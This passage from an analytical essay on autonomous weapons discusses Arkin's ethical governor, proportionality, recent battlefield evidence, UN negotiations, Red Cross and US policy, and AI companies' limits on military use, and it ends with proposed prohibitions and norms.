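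| Whose instructions count | Which tasks residents, staff, relatives and visitors may each order, and which nobody may, such as removing a walking frame to keep someone in bed | The law for forbidden tasks; the person for most of the rest |

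## Weapons: the law of war and the decision to kill

A drone that obeys an officer's order to destroy a clinic treating only civilians is aligned with the officer, but the attack is a war crime. Because weapons are made to do harm, their norms have to rule out unlawful attacks like this one, and those norms do little good if the officer can switch them off.

The enemy also tries to make the weapon fail. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes engineers who spent six days training a robot to detect US Marines by having them walk around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. RCRC Conference (2022), a Red Cross and Red Crescent report, warns that image-recognition software is "brittle" and that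 opponents can manipulate it. An enemy who understands the software could also put a decoy beside a school so that the weapon attacks there. Tests on last year's footage will therefore overstate how well a weapon performs against an enemy who has since studied it.

Secrecy makes the failures hard to count. Waymo had to report its school-bus failures to a regulator, but armies usually classify their target lists, rules of engagement and strike footage, so some of the best-documented mistakes killed allies. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a missile, and the government published a summary, though the families of dead civilians seldom get that much information.

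### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed his ethical governor to block unlawful attacks proposed by a robot's other software. He sets out the design in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which cuts the power when the engine runs too fast. It works in five steps:

1. Before the mission, people write the law of war and the rules of engagement as constraints. Some forbid an attack, such as one on a cemetery. Others require one, such as an order to destroy tanks in a certain area.
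2. When the robot's control software proposes an attack, the governor gathers evidence about the target and its surroundings from sensors and mission data.
3. The governor checks the constraints. Permission to fire is off by default. It comes on only if the attack would break no prohibition and at least one order requires it.
4. The governor estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon, aiming pattern and firing position. It looks for a combination that is likely to destroy the target and keeps the harm within a limit, which is higher for more important targets.
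5. If no combination qualifies, the governor vetoes the attack.

In symbols, permission to fire in situation s requires that

f(s) = 0 for every f in F, and o(s) = 1 for at least one o in O

where F is the set of prohibitions, each scoring 1 if the attack would break it, and O is the set of orders, each scoring 1 if it applies.

One strength of Arkin's governor is that the robot doesn't fire unless an order covers the situation, whereas GenEth's driving principle allowed whatever the ethicist had forgotten to exclude. But if a broad order covers the situation, the governor can veto the attack only on grounds that somebody has written down.

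Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulation based on a real case. In 2006 an American drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan, and US forces held their fire, reportedly because the men were in a cemetery. The simulated governor also withheld permission to fire. The test shows that the logic works if the machine is given the facts. A cemetery's location is easy to supply because it is on the map and doesn't change.

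The design also responds to mistakes. If an attack does more harm than the robot predicted, the software increases a variable that Arkin calls guilt, and above a threshold the robot stops using its more destructive weapons. This works only if someone or something finds out how many people the attack killed, and a drone that has just brought down a building can't see who is under it.

### Whether machines could outdo soldiers

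Arkin claims only that machines could eventually break the law of war less often than soldiers do, not that they would be perfect. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of its target. It doesn't get frightened or want revenge. It might also combine information from more sensors than a person could, and report crimes by the soldiers around it.

He supports the claim with a 2006 survey in which the US Army's medical service questioned soldiers and Marines who had fought in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. These figures are good evidence that human soldiers set a low standard, but they don't show that a machine could meet it. They also leave out the soldiers who refuse repugnant orders.

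Arkin himself has supported a moratorium on these weapons until they can match human soldiers, and he had narrow tasks in mind, with robots working alongside troops. His claim should therefore be judged task by task. Two tasks are especially revealing: recognising who is no longer a target, and deciding how many civilian deaths a target is worth.

### Rifles, shovels and raised hands

Distinction depends on where an army uses a machine as well as on how accurate the machine is. Suppose a drone flies over farmland where 20 men carry rifles and 980 farmers carry tools, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will mark 19 of the armed men and 49 of the farmers as targets, so about 72% of its targets will be farmers. If the same drone flew over a trench that held only soldiers, it could make the same mistakes about rifles without killing any civilians.

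A fighter can also stop being a lawful target within a second. Under Additional Protocol I, nobody may attack a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he doesn't fight or try to escape. The governor needs only one more prohibition to cover this, but it is hard to tell when the prohibition applies. A surrendering man might raise only one arm because the other is broken, and a wounded man crawling across a field might be heading for a ditch or for his rifle.

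In 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone by gesturing at its camera. The Ukrainians dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he did. He and the drone's operator improvised this exchange, and a program trained to recognise white flags might have missed his gestures. A Red Cross legal adviser told NPR that current systems can't understand context as people do, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

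Arkin reasonably replies that a soldier who hesitates over a doubtful surrender may die, while an army whose robot waits risks only the robot. Designers could therefore have the robot hold fire whenever there is doubt. But enemy soldiers would soon learn to stop the robot by raising their hands, and some would then pick up their rifles again. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is itself a crime, but a commander who kept losing robots this way would be tempted to relax the rule against firing when in doubt, and outsiders would probably never hear about the change.

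### A truck beside a block of flats

Suppose a drone finds an ammunition truck parked beside a block of flats. A simplified governor limits expected civilian deaths to zero for a target of low importance, one for medium and three for high. It would choose the attack most likely to succeed within that limit. These figures are invented.

| Attack | Chance of destroying the truck | Expected civilian deaths | Chosen if the truck's importance is |
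|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 95% | 6 | Never |
| Small bomb | 85% | 2 | High |
| Small missile from the far side | 70% | 0.5 | Medium |
| Wait for the truck to leave town | 40% | 0 | Low |

The governor is useful here because it rejects the large bomb and finds the missile shot from the far side, which a hurried officer might not have considered. The duty to take precautions includes looking for such alternatives, and a computer can check thousands of them.

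It helps much less with proportionality, because whoever set the limits has already decided how many deaths each class of target is worth. In the study by De Wijze and colleagues, neither officers nor experts in law and ethics came close to agreeing on such numbers. Somebody also has to judge the military value of destroying the truck. Its shells may be about to destroy a battalion, or a ceasefire may start at midnight and leave them unused, and a drone cannot take the ceasefire into account unless somebody has given it that information.

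A limit can also permit an attack whose added military benefit doesn't justify the added deaths. If the truck's importance is high, the governor selects the small bomb over the missile. The bomb raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points and the expected civilian deaths by 1.5, which averages ten more civilians killed for each extra truck destroyed. An officer comparing the two attacks might well decide that this is too many, but the governor doesn't compare the extra deaths with the extra chance of success, because both attacks are within the limit. Engineers could add this comparison, but someone would still have to decide how many deaths an extra truck justifies.

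The law gives a further reason not to leave this to a machine. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, states that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". So the law requires the person who launches the weapon to judge whether its attacks will be proportionate. But as ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* points out, the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, where or when. She can still make that judgement if the weapon attacks only warships in an empty stretch of sea, but not if the drone has yet to find its target, such as a truck in a street she has never seen.

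### Whether accurate killing by machine would be wrong

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never hit the wrong person. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that killing someone is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether it is justified. A machine can establish that a man matches a description, but it can't understand what it means to end his life. Asaro draws on the legal idea of due process. Few people would accept a computer that sentenced defendants to death, even if it convicted fewer innocent people than juries do.

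The Red Cross has made a similar case, which L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarises as the loss of human agency, human dignity and moral responsibility. Public feeling seems to support this case to some extent, since the Dutch defence staff Verdiesen surveyed thought a human-operated drone showed more respect for dignity.

One reply is that war already kills people without anybody considering them as individuals. A gunner who fires at a map reference doesn't know who is standing there. Amanda Sharkey, who opposes autonomous weapons, concluded in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) that they offend against dignity but are not unique in doing so, and advised campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. Another reply is that a person does decide to kill, when she writes the target description or launches the weapon. A third is that a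 soldier about to die presumably cares much more about whether he has to die than about who or what made the decision.

The replies show that dignity doesn't separate autonomous weapons from artillery as clearly as Asaro would like. But they leave out a practical difference. Someone who has picked out a particular man can still change her mind because he looks about fifteen or has started to wave, which is impossible for someone who wrote a target description six months earlier. This difference matters most when the target is a person. A radar station can't surrender, so destroying it raises fewer of these doubts, even though its operators may die.

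Precision can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that an army has a duty to use remotely piloted drones if they do the job as well and spare its own soldiers unnecessary risk. A similar argument applies to civilians. The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, so a commander might be obliged to use an available autonomous weapon if it would kill fewer civilians than the alternatives.

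The argument is sound if its premise is true, but the premise is hard to establish while armies keep their results secret. The weapon should also often be compared with a human operator using the same sensors and missile, since much of the precision comes from those. Cheap, precise weapons may also lead armies to attack more often. If a new weapon halved civilian deaths from 0.4 to 0.2 per attack but an army attacked three times as often, deaths would rise by half. The extra attacks might sometimes shorten the war, but a commander choosing a weapon for one attack can't know whether they will.

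### What is known from current wars

Claims about "killer robots" often mix autonomous weapons with software that suggests targets to a person, who may review them carefully or hardly at all. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautions that public information doesn't always show how involved people were in a given attack.

The best evidence of autonomous attack comes from defences and other weapons aimed at military equipment. ICRC (2026), a Red Cross paper from March, says these weapons are used against missiles, radars and warships in present-day conflicts, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. The paper is a reliable source on military practice, and it also warns that armies are loosening the limits on where they use such weapons and against what. IBTimes UK, relaying the news agency DPA in November, reported that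 experts see no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. The two accounts conflict less if DPA's experts meant weapons that target people or roam freely.

In Ukraine, software commonly takes over for roughly the last 500 metres of a drone's approach to its target, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). This report is second-hand but fits other accounts. Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons. At 100 kilometres an hour, they take 18 seconds to cover that distance. That is long enough for a soldier to drop his rifle and raise his hands, but nobody can call off the drone if the link is down.

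The drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is a stronger candidate for an autonomous attack than the most famous earlier case, in Libya. The evidence is still only moderate, because the drone's likely target is an inference that its makers have no reason to confirm. In the Libyan case, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters and could attack without a data link. The panel didn't establish that the drones had chosen their own targets that day, or that they had killed anyone.

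In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones. Semi-autonomous drones carried out some of the strikes. The UN is a good source for the casualties, but the figure doesn't show how many of them involved autonomy.

The evidence from Gaza mainly concerns software that recommends targets. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army used it knowing that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that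 the target was a man.

The officers also said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Arkin's governor would apply this kind of limit, and software could have enforced it perfectly. The Israeli army denied using a system that identifies terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The agreement of six insiders on such details is substantial evidence, but they are anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the system.

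Mother Jones reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude in the war against Iran. The report is second-hand and doesn't show what the model contributed to any particular strike. At the reported pace of 1,000 targets a day, reviewing each target for ten minutes would take 167 hours of work for one day's list. The military could have assigned enough people to do this, but nobody outside it knows whether it did.

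### The Red Cross position and American policy

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, it also wants to ban those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others only under human supervision, where civilians are absent, and with strict limits on their targets, area, duration and scale. This addresses the problems above quite well, because it mostly keeps machines out of situations that call for judgements about surrender or proportionality.

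The ban on targeting people has military disadvantages. An army could not leave an autonomous gun to defend a base against infantry at night, and a drone that lost its radio link could not look for soldiers by itself. But software could still follow a soldier whom an operator had chosen.

American policy is more permissive. The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but the directive does not specify which levels are appropriate.

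Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. They check that a weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or request an operator's input. Realistic tests have to include an enemy who adapts. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

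These are serious engineering requirements, and the one about an adaptive enemy addresses the cardboard box problem. But the directive is internal policy, so the department that wants the weapons also judges whether they comply and can rewrite the rules.

### What the expert group agreed

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its draft of December 2025 would have prohibited autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest, through measures such as these:

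- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during use
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself
- restricting it to military objects within a defined perimeter
- testing it realistically, training its operators, and guarding against automation bias.

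The list closely resembles an operational design domain for a weapon. Read literally, its restriction to military objects would rule out attacks on people, but the list covered only what states "should" do.

The group adopted a weaker text by consensus in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes. The final version keeps the need for human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the law of war. It drops references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair had already removed a paragraph because delegations couldn't agree on how binding its wording should be. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*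 (2026), an automatic transcript, records that Austria regretted losing the paragraph because it dealt with manufacture.

The loss of predictability and reliability is the most worrying, because dangerous machines are ordinarily expected to have both. ICRC (2019) noted that industry standards for self-driving cars and industrial robots already set stringent requirements for them. The damage may be limited, since the chair told a later meeting that the adopted measures still depend on people being able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

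Not everyone interprets the surviving words the same way. Before the adoption, Turkey said for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant human control, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. Under the chair's interpretation, the definition may not cover a weapon sent against a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation of tanks. Armies will therefore have a reason to describe their targets as specific groups.

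### Two more years in Geneva

The convention's members began meeting on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea opposed it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Khaama Press reports that Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, but the proposal failed.

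The talks ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and can recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. The conference's chair said that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a digest of press reports. The group now has to produce an instrument rather than just keep talking, but those countries can still prevent it from having legal force.

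*Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, a Bulgarian news report citing Newsweek, describes a working paper in which the United States argued that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons and that nobody has shown them to be inherently indiscriminate. The United States preferred voluntary rules because states can adopt and update such rules faster than a treaty, and because they avoid creating a separate regime for the countries that ratify. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians.

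The point about speed holds for technical limits, which may need revising every year or two. It matters little for a ban on targeting people, because the reasons for that ban don't depend on the current state of software. States could put the prohibitions in a treaty and leave the technical details to guidelines. The American claim about civilians may also be true of some weapons, such as missiles that can break off an attack, but not of a drone that searches a town for men with rifles.

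Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. The convention's members set a precedent for acting early in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. Russia and the United States both later joined that ban. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because armies find them much more useful and because a software update can turn a permitted weapon into a forbidden one.

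Ukraine relies on these weapons, but it was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or would have accepted one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

### What developers refuse to supply

With no treaty in place, some limits have come from the companies that sell AI to armies. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but that the weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

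OpenAI then announced an agreement with the Pentagon that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The agreement cites Directive 3000.09, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so this restriction may forbid less than it seems to. A year earlier, by contrast, Google had removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

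These restrictions depend on contracts, and a government can look for a supplier that imposes fewer. They also focus on autonomous attack, so Claude's reported use against Iran would be compatible with Anthropic's refusal if people made the final decisions, however quickly they made them.

### What norms for weapons must cover

Weapons need more outright prohibitions than cars or care robots do, because experts disagree about proportionality and the people at risk have no say. Expert norms should forbid:

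- autonomous weapons that target people, since a machine can't reliably recognise surrender, wounds or a civilian holding a tool
- weapons whose effects the person launching them can't predict and limit
- any autonomous attack likely to kill civilians, unless a person has judged that particular attack and can still call it off
- weapons that change their own target types, area or mission after launch
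- software that lets a commander remove the legal prohibitions, as opposed to adding stricter ones.

This would leave lawful uses, such as intercepting missiles or attacking warships far from civilian shipping. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* cites a 2020 report by the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that recommends combining controls on the weapon itself, on its environment and on how people supervise it. It also insists that decisions made earlier can't replace control during use. For each permitted weapon, the norms would have to settle several further matters:

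- **Targets and place.** Officers and lawyers should list the objects that the weapon may attack, all of them military by nature, and set a maximum area, duration and number of attacks.
- **Doubt.** Engineers need a threshold of confidence below which the weapon holds fire. They should set it using the proportion of civilian objects in the area where the army will use the weapon, and commanders should not be able to lower it during a battle.
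- **Deception.** Before each major software update reaches the troops, an independent team should try to fool the weapon with decoys, disguises and jamming.
- **Loss of contact.** The weapon should abandon its attack or disable itself if the link fails, unless the person who launched it could already foresee what it would hit.
- **Recommended targets.** Software that only suggests targets needs a published error rate, and a reviewer needs enough time and evidence to reject a suggestion. The norm should cap the number of targets one reviewer may approve in an hour.
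- **Civilian harm.** A named officer should record the expected deaths and the military reason before any attack that might kill civilians. Fixed allowances by rank or type of target should not replace that judgement.
- **Records and redress.** The weapon should store what it detected and why it fired. Investigators outside the unit need access to those records and to the place it struck, and the state that used the weapon should compensate civilians even if no individual was at fault.
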